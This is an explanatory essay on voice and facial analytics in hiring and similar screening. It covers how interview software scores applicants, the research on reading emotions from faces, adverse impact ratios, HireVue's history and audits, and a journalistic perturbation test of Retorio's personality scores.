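# Voice and Video Analytics in Hiring, Insurance and Lending, and What They Imply for AI Models That Profile Speakers

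## How software draws conclusions from a voice or a face

Voice analytics is software that draws conclusions about a person from a recording of their speech, using how they sound, what they say, or both. Companies have sold it since the early 2000s. Insurers have bought it to detect claimants who lie, employers to identify conscientious applicants, and lenders to predict who will repay. A related technology, emotion recognition, infers what someone feels or intends from their face, voice or body signals. General-purpose AI models that take in speech directly can now make some of the same inferences, although they weren't designed to do so.

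Employers combine these technologies in automated video interviews. The applicant answers set questions on camera with no interviewer present, and software may transcribe and score the answers. HireVue, an American company, is the best-known seller. *When algorithms evaluate people* cites industry surveys in which 43% of organizations used AI in hiring, up from 26% a year earlier, though that figure covers all kinds of AI hiring tools.

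### From recording to decision

An applicant for a management traineeship might read a question on a laptop about how they usually behave when they join a new team, and why. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, put that question and five others to 646 paid volunteers in a mock application. They published every step, which vendors rarely do, so their study is a convenient example.

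The applicant gets one attempt and talks for a minute or two. The recording captures the applicant's voice and face, along with the room, the lighting and the microphone's quality.

Software then extracts acoustic features, which are measurements of the sound rather than the words. It cuts the recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures each one. Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds. It depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, very roughly 120 times a second for a typical man and 200 for a typical woman. Speaking rate is the number of syllables or words per second. A pause is a stretch in which the sound level stays below a threshold for longer than a minimum time, both set by the designer. The software reduces a two-minute answer to a row of numbers by calculating the averages and ranges of these measurements.

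Many newer systems replace hand-picked measurements, such as pitch and pauses, with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces from the clip. The individual numbers have no meaning on their own. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) reduce each utterance to 192 such numbers and pass them to a small classifier. Embeddings tend to work better than the hand-picked measurements, but nobody can identify which number led to an applicant's rejection.

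Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model scores the text. The transcript's share of mistakes (the word error rate) varies from speaker to speaker. A third program estimates the face's "action units", which are named muscle movements such as raising the inner brow. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used iMotions, a commercial package that scores 17 of these movements at 30 frames a second and combines them into ratings from 0 to 100 for joy, sadness, fear and other emotions.

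The software needs examples to learn from before it can make a judgment. These can be past outcomes, such as who stayed in the job, or human ratings. Zhang and colleagues used twelve raters, who had nine hours of training and scored volunteers from 1 to 5 on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. At least three raters watched each volunteer, and their average score became the "ground truth", the answer the model has to reproduce. The team fitted models on 452 volunteers, tuned them on 64 and tested them on the remaining 130.

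Out comes a score. The employer then ranks applicants or sets a cut-off, and somebody does or doesn't get a call.

Most of the predictive accuracy came from the words. The best model that used only the transcript missed the raters' marks by about 0.35 of a point on the five-point scale (a mean squared error of 0.125), and the best model that combined words, voice and face did almost exactly as well (0.123). The best face-only model had an error of 0.161 and the best voice-only model 0.190. The results table has no baseline that gives every applicant the average mark, but two face models of different design have identical errors on all four traits, to three decimals, as one would expect if both had learned to do that. Their error averages 0.214. If that reading is right, the best voice model was only slightly better than a program that ignores the applicant. The two models built on traditional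 acoustic features were off by about 1.8 and 2.3 points, so large an error that the fitting probably failed, and their results are little evidence for or against the usefulness of pitch and pauses.

### Four kinds of inference

Software can use the same clip to draw conclusions about who is speaking, what demographic group they belong to, what they are like or how they feel, and what they will do later. Vendors often sell these inferences together, though some are much harder to check than others.

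Identity is the easiest conclusion to check because a voice either belongs to the account holder or doesn't, so a tester with labeled recordings can count the software's errors.

Demographic traits also have true answers outside the recording, though not always clean ones. Rahman and colleagues tested their classifiers on recordings of celebrities:

| Trait | Correct from one utterance | Random guessing, weighted by group size | Source of the true answer |
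|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 99% | 55% | Dataset's own records |
| Age (3 bands) | 76% | 71% | Birth date and year of recording |
| Accent (29 classes) | 64% | 39% | Nationality on Wikipedia |
| Profession (6 groups) | 53% | 42% | Wikipedia |

The 76% for age is only five points above the 71% that guessing gets. The accent labels used as the correct answers are speakers' nationalities, which are a poor stand-in for the accent of anyone who moved countries as a child. Weak guesses can still identify people when combined. When the team pooled many utterances per speaker, the four inferred traits together singled out 32% of a group of 72 people.

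No official record exists of a person's emotions or personality. A researcher can ask the person, who may give flattering answers when a job is at stake, or ask observers, who can judge only from outward behavior. The two don't agree very well. When Zhang and colleagues compared their raters' marks with the volunteers' own questionnaires, the correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) ranged from .22 for honesty-humility to .42 for extraversion. A model that copied the raters perfectly would still disagree with most people's account of themselves. Many studies of voice and personality use a weaker standard, first impressions, as *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* points out.

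Future behavior eventually leaves a record. A missed loan payment is a matter of fact, while the record of job performance is often a supervisor's opinion. Both records arrive months or years later and cover only people who got the job or the loan, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no chance to show the mistake. Zhang and colleagues have no job-performance data. Their nearest substitute is ratings from professional recruiters, who scored four competencies and overall interview performance. The four competency ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in the overall rating, and the team concludes that all five reflect one underlying quality, interview effectiveness. The recruiters may also have formed a single impression of each interviewee and based all five ratings on it.

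### Reliability, validity and shortcuts

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently the same person gets the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well the score measures or predicts what the test's makers say it does. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, stress that validity requires reliability, but a test can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, software that scored applicants' "conscientiousness" by counting the letters in their surnames would be reliable, because it would give the same answer every time, but it wouldn't be valid.

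Reliability is at least easy to check. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook that sets the minimum reliability at .90, and preferably .95, for tests used to make decisions about individuals. They tested two products that infer personality from résumés and online profiles. One of them, Crystal, often gave different scores when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. Human judgment can fall short of the textbook standard too. In the Zhang study, recruiters' ratings of interview performance had a reliability of .38, or .58 if we ignore that some recruiters were stricter than others.

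Validity is harder, because a model can track an outcome for the wrong reason. The fitting procedure has no concept of diligence. It keeps whatever pattern in the recordings goes along with the marks, and plenty of patterns do:

- **Accent.** If past raters marked down people with a certain accent, a model that reproduces the ratings faithfully will mark them down too.
- **Sex.** Pitch gives it away almost at once. In the Zhang study, gender was clearly related to the raters' marks for emotionality and more weakly to several others, so the training labels already carried it. Faces carry it as well: the women in Choi and colleagues' study showed stronger positive expressions than the men during funny clips, although both reported about the same amount of joy.
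- **Illness and disability.** A cold changes the voice, and a stroke can slow speech and lengthen the pauses. Autistic people's expressions can look more or less intense than other people's depending on the part of the face, according to *Mismatching Expressions*, so a score for "warmth" could easily become a score for not being autistic.
- **Equipment and appearance.** Zhang and colleagues had to discard 51 of their 793 recruits because of corrupted audio. Choi and colleagues checked the cases in which iMotions gave implausibly high readings and found that it had taken make-up or eyebrow shape for sadness and naturally large eyes for fear.

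Some shortcuts even help predict the outcome. People with expensive phones may repay loans more often, and expensive phones may record cleaner sound. A lender's voice score could then predict default a little better than chance by picking up the phone's sound quality. An explanation such as honesty in the voice would be false, and the score would stop working once cheap phones got better microphones.

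### Do faces show what people feel?

The most thorough critique of emotion recognition is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), by five scientists in fields ranging from psychology to computer vision. They examine what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They argue that a link between scowling and anger is not enough to infer anger from a scowl. People must also scowl most of the time when they are angry and seldom when they are not, and both patterns must hold across situations and cultures.

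The review relies on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants to estimate how often the expected face appears. People made the predicted face in about 19% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion averaged .32. That is better than chance but far too weak to read emotions reliably from faces. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight produced the supposedly genuine smile that reaches the eyes, and all eight were interacting with someone when they did. The review also found that most studies don't report how often people make the face without the emotion. This is a serious gap for anyone screening large numbers of people, since false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when the thing sought is rare. The review found no study that systematically measured spontaneous faces during emotional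 events in remote, small-scale societies. It concludes that the commercial products detect facial movements, not emotional expressions.

Defenders of the older theory, basic emotion theory, have disputed a later version of the same pooled analysis. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) estimated that emotions and their predicted facial expressions occur together at a rate of .13 for complete expressions and .23 when partial ones count, with a correlation of .30 for intensity. They concluded that the link is not reliable. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the effect is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology, and that the original analysis left out studies, such as those of amusement, that would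 have increased it further.

The disagreement is more about what "reliable" means than about the numbers. A correlation of .30 is a good result for a psychological theory, but it means that one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, which is very little evidence for judging whether a particular applicant is anxious today. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists the explanations that the theory's supporters give for the weak match: people follow social rules about what to show, they regulate their feelings, their facial muscles differ, and measurement is noisy. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* reports that newer versions of the theory also give context a role. These points may rescue the theory, but they don't help software that has only a person's masked expression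 to work from.

The best evidence for the proponents is probably a very large experiment by researchers at universities, Google and Hume AI, a company that sells expression-measuring software. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. Instead of starting from the six stock emotions, they used the data to work out which facial patterns went with which of 21 kinds of reported feeling. When they averaged the faces of many viewers, expression predicted the average feeling a video produced with a correlation of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. With one viewer's face, the correlations were .26 and .14. The method might therefore help a film studio gauge how an audience reacts to a scene, but an interview has only one face to analyze. The volunteers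 were also told to use their faces expressively.

Cowen and colleagues found that a model fitted to American faces had almost no success with Japanese ones (.01) until they adjusted for the lower intensity of Japanese expressions, after which it reached .67. They take this as evidence that expressions mean similar things in both countries, which seems fair, although the Japanese sample had only 61 people. The result also suggests that a model sold abroad without such an adjustment could give meaningless results. Cowen and colleagues reject the idea that particular emotions can be diagnosed from particular facial movements.

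In studies from 2026, facial movements still only partly matched people's emotions. Choi and colleagues studied 148 Korean adults and found that face scores correlated with reported joy (.43) and, less strongly, anxiety (.28), but any correlation with sadness was indistinguishable from chance. For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers recounting moments of 22 positive emotions. Five of the emotions, including admiration and awe, had no distinctive facial movement. Others had movements that were only slightly more common than usual. For example, people raised their chins in 74% of the clips about determination, only 4% more often than across all the emotions. The team also discarded 15 of the 25 movements their software measured because its results differed too often from those of a trained human coder. Since there was only one coder,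 some of the errors may have been the coder's.

### The adverse impact ratio

Audits of hiring software in the United States often check whether one group passes less often than another. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 200 men and 200 women take a scored interview and 100 men and 70 women pass, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.70. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign under federal guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. In this example, ten more women would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

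A low ratio is a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer can still defend the test by showing that it relates to the job. A high ratio covers only the groups included in the audit. Audits usually compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a system could fail every deaf applicant without the audit showing a problem.

The ratio also doesn't measure validity. A program could ignore the interview, run each applicant's file number through a fixed scrambling formula, and pass everyone whose result is even. About half the men and half the women would pass, so the ratio would be near 1 in a large enough pool. The program would also be perfectly reliable, because the same file number always gives the same result. But it would reject about half of the best applicants, and an auditor who looked only at group pass rates couldn't tell.

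## HireVue's interview scores and the audits of them

HireVue began by recording interviews and added automated scoring later. In an undated statement from when it still analyzed faces, the company described scoring as an option that only some customers bought. By January 2021 that share was about 20%, and the other customers had people watch the videos, according to Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. Even so, the software analyzed millions of interviews in 2020, according to Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*.

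### Scoring at its height

HireVue sold custom and pre-built assessments. For a custom assessment, the employer chose an outcome to predict, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews. HireVue built a model from data on the employer's top performers, and the software estimated each applicant's chance of success by comparing them with people already in the job. For a pre-built assessment, the software scored applicants on general qualities such as adaptability, and HireVue trained it to match human ratings or the results of established psychological tests.

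If a model learns from a firm's top performers, and the best-reviewed salespeople there are mostly young men who talk in a certain way, it may treat that way of talking as a sign of a good salesperson.

HireVue's software took in the applicant's words, the sound of the voice, and facial movements such as a smile or a furrowed brow. According to *In re HireVue*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, the company claimed to collect tens of thousands of data points from each video. It attributed 10% to 30% of an applicant's score to facial expressions and the rest to language, which leaves the weight of the voice unclear. Elsewhere HireVue called expressions a very small percentage of the characteristics its models reviewed. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can give a few measurements a lot of weight.

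HireVue argued that its system was fairer than a human interviewer. It said that people are biased and inconsistent, whereas its staff tested every model for bias before and after launch and removed whatever caused it. It also claimed that the software never detected age, gender or race and predicted performance more accurately than human evaluators, and that one customer had reported a 16% increase in "diversity hires".

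The point about inconsistency is sound because the recruiters in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same interview. The claim of blindness is much weaker. A voice usually reveals the speaker's sex, and HireVue itself checked each input for correlation with race, gender and age, which would have been pointless if the inputs carried no such information. HireVue cited no study for the claim about accuracy, and it gave no figures on who applied to the customer with the 16% increase.

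### EPIC's complaint and the make-up artists

On November 6, 2019, EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accusing HireVue of deceptive and unfair practices.

The deception charge depended on the definition of facial recognition. HireVue said it did not use facial recognition, by which it meant identifying people from their faces, and called its own technology "expression recognition". EPIC replied that the FTC's definition also covers software that analyzes the geometry of a face to predict expressions or emotions. HireVue's denial was false under that definition, although anyone who read its full explanation would have learned that software was studying their expressions. Similar questions about face data later reached the courts under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law.

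To show unfairness, EPIC had to argue that the practice caused substantial injury, that applicants couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh the harm. It pointed out that more than 700 employers used HireVue and that applicants couldn't see their scores or find out how the software produced them. EPIC also asked the FTC to treat the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, as established public policy that HireVue had violated. This argument was more ambitious because the principles are not legally binding.

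The FTC doesn't appear to have acted. EPIC's page on the case lists the complaint and press coverage up to June 2021, but no settlement or order. The FTC can investigate a company without announcing it, so a private inquiry is possible. Kahn reported that HireVue denied doing anything illegal.

A case in Britain illustrates EPIC's point about secrecy. Three make-up artists at MAC, a subsidiary of Estée Lauder, had to reapply for their own jobs and take a HireVue interview. The software assessed their answers and expressions, and Estée Lauder made them redundant partly on the basis of the result, according to The Times' *Payout for Estée Lauder women ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022). They had to describe how they would apply make-up instead of applying it, and one of them found this difficult. When she asked why she had failed, she got an answer about algorithms and 15,000 data points.

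The women settled out of court, so no court decided whether the assessment was lawful or accurate. Estée Lauder said it had briefed them fully, and it defended its combination of HireVue and human judgment. The company also used other data on their job performance, and it is unknown how much the video score contributed to its decision. Still, the women already worked there, so the company could have observed their work directly.

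### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, dated the change to March 2020. HireVue said it made the change because software had become much better at interpreting language, so visual data no longer added much. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said the gain wasn't worth the public concern.

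Zuloaga's comments to SHRM suggest that expressions could make up 10% to 30% of a score yet add almost nothing to its accuracy because they often go together with what people say. If enthusiastic answers usually come with a smile, a model can base part of the score on each, and removing the smile then barely reduces accuracy because the words carry the same information. But an applicant who gave the same enthusiastic answer with a still face, perhaps because of facial paralysis, could have lost marks while the employer gained almost nothing.

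HireVue produced these figures itself, but they are consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that adding voice and face to the transcript barely changed the accuracy of their models. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs, facial analysis correlated far less with performance than the other elements did, but HireVue did not concede that facial analysis had been invalid.

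HireVue described its decision to drop video analysis as proactive. Engler disputed this, noting that it came after widespread criticism and the FTC complaint. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to the change. The removal was gradual. Existing models kept their visual features until their annual review, and Fortune (2021) was still reporting in June that HireVue had "begun phasing out" the tool.

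### The ORCAA audit

The January 2021 announcement also included the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Its founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithmic decisions. Parker told HR Brew that HireVue wanted outside evaluations partly to build trust (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

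ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's pre-built assessments, hiring students and others early in their careers. It does not cover custom assessments. In the use ORCAA examined, the software scored eight competencies from video answers and games. The employer then invited the highest-ranked applicants to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

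ORCAA called its method an extended conversation. It read HireVue's documents and asked the people involved how the system could fail them. Those it lists are HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA placed their concerns on a grid, picked out the most serious and agreed on a list of tasks with HireVue. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data. Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and that the auditors had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people.

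ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It based this partly on HireVue's own tests of pass rates. HireVue would not release a model if a group's adverse impact ratio was clearly below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. If the evidence was mixed, it advised employers not to reject anyone on the score. It also removed inputs that closely tracked race, gender or age if they did little to predict the outcome, but it could keep those that predicted well as long as the finished model passed the other tests.

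The software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. The most concrete finding, from an analysis prompted by the audit, was that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". In response, HireVue let the software score these answers, which closed the gap in review rates.

The change may not have helped the applicants. A reviewer might have taken a second look at someone who froze, while a model trained on raters' marks will presumably score "I don't know" very low. ORCAA published no pass rates for these applicants before or after the change.

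Other questions were still open when ORCAA wrote its report. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but not regional accents, and it was still studying how accents affected the transcripts and scores. Some groups seemed more likely to abandon an assessment. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which of the promised fixes the company had made.

### How HireVue used the result

HireVue's press release quoted the favorable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging example because hard cases are more informative.

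Engler argued that HireVue had presented a narrow audit as a general finding of fairness. Critics of HireVue had mostly objected to its facial analysis and predictions of job performance, and the audit had tested neither. Engler also worried about auditing in general, because the client pays the auditor, the auditor makes many subjective choices, and nobody penalizes an auditor who misses a problem. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. O'Neil declined to comment to either Engler or The Markup.

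HireVue replied that the press release had named the specific scenario and that anyone could download the report. Readers first had to sign a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, and Engler said the agreement barred them from quoting the report. Zuloaga added that the audited case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Engler believed that ORCAA had proposed something broader, but the report contains no such proposal.

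The critics were right that HireVue oversold the audit, since it called the audited case representative after ORCAA had warned that it might not be. They had less reason to dismiss the audit itself, which found a difference in how the system treated minority candidates. ORCAA gave HireVue credit for volunteering, since most companies commission no independent audit.

### The New York audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy in Washington, to audit its algorithms (HireVue, 2023). Unlike ORCAA, DCI interviewed nobody and calculated pass rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

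DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer posted online, covers ten scores for interns and new graduates. It used data on applicants from across the country in 2021 and 2022. HireVue sorts applicants into top, middle and bottom tiers, and the audit counted those in the top two as passing. Most ratios were above 0.8. The table shows two results for large groups and all four results below 0.8.

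| Score | Group | Applicants in group | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Women | 9,121 | Men | 0.98 |
| Communication | Asian | 9,244 | White | 0.87 |
| Adaptability | Women of two or more races | 63 | Black men | 0.79 |
| Agreeableness | Two or more races | 97 | Asian | 0.79 |
| Relationship building | Hispanic men | 143 | White women | 0.79 |
| Safety and compliance | Black men | 106 | White women | 0.75 |

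The low ratios are all for small groups, and with this many comparisons a few will be low by chance. I would not dismiss the last one, though. On average 57% of the Black men passed, against 77% of the white women, and in a single test a gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance. DCI warns that the usual calculations don't apply to its pooled figures, so we can't tell from the table whether this gap did.

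Pooling can also hide a serious problem at one employer. DCI calculated a ratio for each employer's version of an assessment and then averaged the ratios, using logarithms. If a group's ratio were 0.6 at one employer and 1.1 at another, the average would be about 0.81, which is above the warning line. DCI also left a group out of an employer's figures if the group made up less than 2% of the applicants, and the tables have no results for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

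An audit's results also depend on which cut-off it tests. The 2023 audit that Pfizer posted covers only the cut-off between the bottom tier and the rest, because that is the one Pfizer uses. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) covers both that cut-off and the one between the top tier and the rest, for applicants assessed between 2022 and 2024. Asian applicants avoided the bottom tier about as often as everyone else, but their impact ratio for reaching the top tier was 0.79, and for Asian men it was 0.74. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could therefore have a disparity against Asian applicants that an audit of the lower cut-off would not show.

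### What neither audit tested

Neither ORCAA nor DCI checked whether people with high scores performed better at their jobs, and DCI's calculations would give the same results even if the scores had nothing to do with work. ORCAA concluded that the models reproduced the marks that trained raters or psychometric tests would have given, but it published no figures.

Neither ORCAA nor DCI had the same people take an interview twice, so their audits contain no evidence that the scores are reliable. They also did not measure how much an applicant's face or voice changed the result, or how disabled applicants scored. ORCAA discussed disability with advocates and noted that HireVue often lacked the data, while DCI considered only the categories in the New York law.

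HireVue commissioned other reviews, including one of its psychological methods by Landers Workforce Science, which HireVue (2021) published. Landers concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. The review is relevant to whether HireVue built its tests competently, which can't be determined from pass rates or interviews with stakeholders.

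### When voice analysis ended

HireVue continued to analyze applicants' voices after it dropped facial analysis. On the day HireVue announced the change, EPIC (2021) objected that the company would go on analyzing speech and intonation. In February 2021 Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were still small factors in the models and that HireVue was reviewing them for bias.

In a later, undated post, HireVue announced that new models would not use tone or pauses and that it was removing them from older models as each came up for review. It gave the same reason as for dropping facial analysis, which was that they added little predictive power. By March 2022, HireVue was saying that its AI did not assess any visual or audio aspects of an interview, including tone of voice (HireVue, 2022). HireVue's *What’s the NYC hiring law?*, a customer guide written before the law took effect, also describes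 interview scores as based on the transcript.

HireVue therefore seems to have made the decision between February 2021 and March 2022. The latest date attributed to HireVue for retiring the last models that analyzed facial or vocal characteristics is February 2023, but the company's explainability statements don't confirm it. If that date is right, HireVue was describing its product as free of voice analysis in 2022, before it had finished removing that analysis. Some applicants in DCI's first audit may then have had their voices scored, and DCI's tables don't separate them from the rest.

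### How HireVue scores interviews now

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes a system that scores only the words in an interview. A program from another company, Rev.ai, transcribes each answer. A language model then turns the transcript into an embedding of 768 numbers that reflects each word's context. HireVue built this model by adapting RoBERTa, an openly available model from Facebook, to interview answers. The adapted model has 19 versions, one for each competency it can score.

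A final program converts the numbers into a mark. HireVue trained it on 99,411 ratings by about 60 people, who judged answers on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". For communication, for example, a disorganized message counts as novice and a well-organized one with a clear purpose counts as expert. Training adjusts the program's weights to bring its marks close to the raters' marks, with penalties to discourage memorizing quirks of the examples and producing large gaps between demographic groups.

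The software once aimed to identify top performers. It now has the more modest target of imitating a trained rater, and HireVue can check how well it does so. The average correlation with the raters' marks is .69, so the software accounts for a little under half of the variation in them. HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which its raters disagreed strongly. If it did the same with the test answers, the correlation somewhat overstates how well the software performs, because the hardest cases are missing.

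HireVue calls its models "completely consistent". Every transcript does go through the same calculation, but an applicant's answers may still be better on one day than another. HireVue also uses the penalty on group gaps to narrow differences in pass rates. DCI's New York audits measure those same differences, so a good ratio is mainly evidence that the adjustment worked.

Applicants can refuse AI scoring, and a recruiter then rates their answers on the same scale. People also review answers that are too short or unclear for the software. HireVue recommends showing employers tiers instead of exact scores, and it leaves the final decision to employers.

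HireVue still lists ORCAA's audit as support and describes it as a detailed analysis of the company's technology and algorithms. ORCAA did the audit in 2020, looked at one use of an earlier system, and did not examine the code.

Because HireVue no longer scores applicants' faces or voices, its scores depend heavily on the transcript. HireVue reports that Rev.ai gets fewer than 10% of words wrong on average for English in the United States, with error rates between 7% and 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. It also compared native with non-native speakers, but it gives no error rate for applicants who are deaf or have speech impairments.

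## Outside tests of personality scores from interviews

HireVue's auditors worked with the company's consent, and neither had the same person take an interview twice. Journalists and psychologists have run checks of that kind independently. The journalists tested commercial products from outside, so they could see only the software's inputs and outputs. The psychologists built their own scoring software, so they could examine every step, but their work is weaker evidence about the products on the market.

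### The bookshelf effect

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that scored applicants' videos for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers said it analyzed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. In February 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, published a test of the software, and the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes their method.

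They made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and style each time. Video producers also edited recordings of a more varied group of people so that each new clip differed from the original in one respect. This is a perturbation test, in which the tester changes one thing that should make no difference and compares the scores.

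According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. An Asian man scored much higher on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or art behind him than in front of a plain wall.

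The edited clips are the stronger evidence because the man with the bookshelf said and did exactly the same thing in both versions. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so her delivery could explain part of the effect of the glasses. Changing the sound had little effect. That could mean that the software coped well with poor audio, or that the voice hardly affected the scores, even though Retorio advertised the product as analyzing voices.

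Retorio replied, "Just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". Human evaluators seem to have the same weakness. *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* (Basch, Roulin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 222 people in Germany that compared a neutral background with ones containing signs of Islam or homosexuality. But companies in this market promise less prejudice than a recruiter, as Bayerischer Rundfunk points out, so saying that a bookshelf would also influence a recruiter is a poor defense. A program also applies the same bias at every employer that uses it, whereas prejudices vary among recruiters.

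Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's co-founder, also said that the product assisted people and was not an automatic filter. At least one customer used it that way. It invited most candidates to a Retorio interview regardless of the impression they had made in the first call, and treated the result as one data point among many. Human review offers limited protection, however, because a recruiter who sees a low conscientiousness score has no way of knowing whether the applicant's glasses caused it.

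### What a perturbation test can prove

Editing books into the background of a man's interview video doesn't change how conscientious he is. If his conscientiousness score changes a lot, at least one of the two scores is wrong, and the tester can conclude this without knowing his true conscientiousness. The method therefore suits outsiders, who rarely have data on applicants' real personalities or later performance. Anyone can try it on the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a demonstration tool whose scores shift with lighting, glasses and image filters. Its makers built it to demonstrate such shifts, so it isn't evidence about any commercial product.

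The tester has to justify calling a change in the input irrelevant. Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, and found that both often produced substantially different personality profiles from a person's résumé and the same person's LinkedIn page. Some difference between the profiles might be legitimate, because the documents have different contents, but the auditors argued that the vendors themselves treated the two documents as interchangeable.

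Passing a perturbation test is no proof of accuracy, since a score can be consistent and still meaningless.

A handful of clips also cannot establish discrimination across a population. The darkened video shows that brightness affected one Black woman's scores. Whether Black applicants in general are disadvantaged depends on how the software responds to many different faces and where the employer sets the cut-off. The headscarf moved the actress's score in the direction most employers would prefer, so her clips do not show that the software penalized Muslim women.

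Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the employer interviews everyone above 60. About 25% pass. If poor lighting lowers every score in one group by five points, only 16% of that group pass, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.63. If it lowers everyone's score equally, the ratio stays at 1, although the software is just as unreliable. A perturbation test can measure how much poor lighting lowers scores, but only data on real applicants can show which of them are affected.

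### What "90% accuracy" meant

Retorio says it trained its software to predict how more than 2,500 assessors rated people in short video clips, using a dataset of more than 12,000 people. If the assessors thought that people with a bookshelf behind them looked organized, the software could learn the same association.

Retorio argued that other people's ratings of a person predict job performance better than self-ratings. But the research it cites for this used ratings from supervisors, co-workers and customers, who had dealt with the person at work. It also cites studies in which strangers' judgments from 30-second clips predicted performance, which is closer to what its assessors did. Neither kind of study tests Retorio's scores.

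Retorio claimed 90% accuracy, meaning that its estimates differed by an average of 10% from the mark a group of humans would have given. That standard is easy to meet. In Hickman, Bosch and colleagues' *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), raters gave 432 students an average mark of 5.45 for conscientiousness, with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the marks follow a bell curve, a program that gave every student 5.45 would be off by about 0.5 on average, or 9%. By Retorio's definition, it would be 91% accurate without analyzing any video. A program that gave every student the average mark for extraversion, on which the students differed more, would be about 80% accurate.

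The agreement between the software and the human raters is more informative. Retorio put it at .53 to .62, where 1 is perfect agreement and giving everyone the same score would get about 0. The software had therefore learned something about how people come across. Retorio called this moderate agreement "perfect" because it had adjusted the human ratings to remove differences between demographic groups and did not want the software to reproduce the stereotypes in the original ratings. This reasonably explains some of the disagreement, but it could also be used to excuse ordinary errors.

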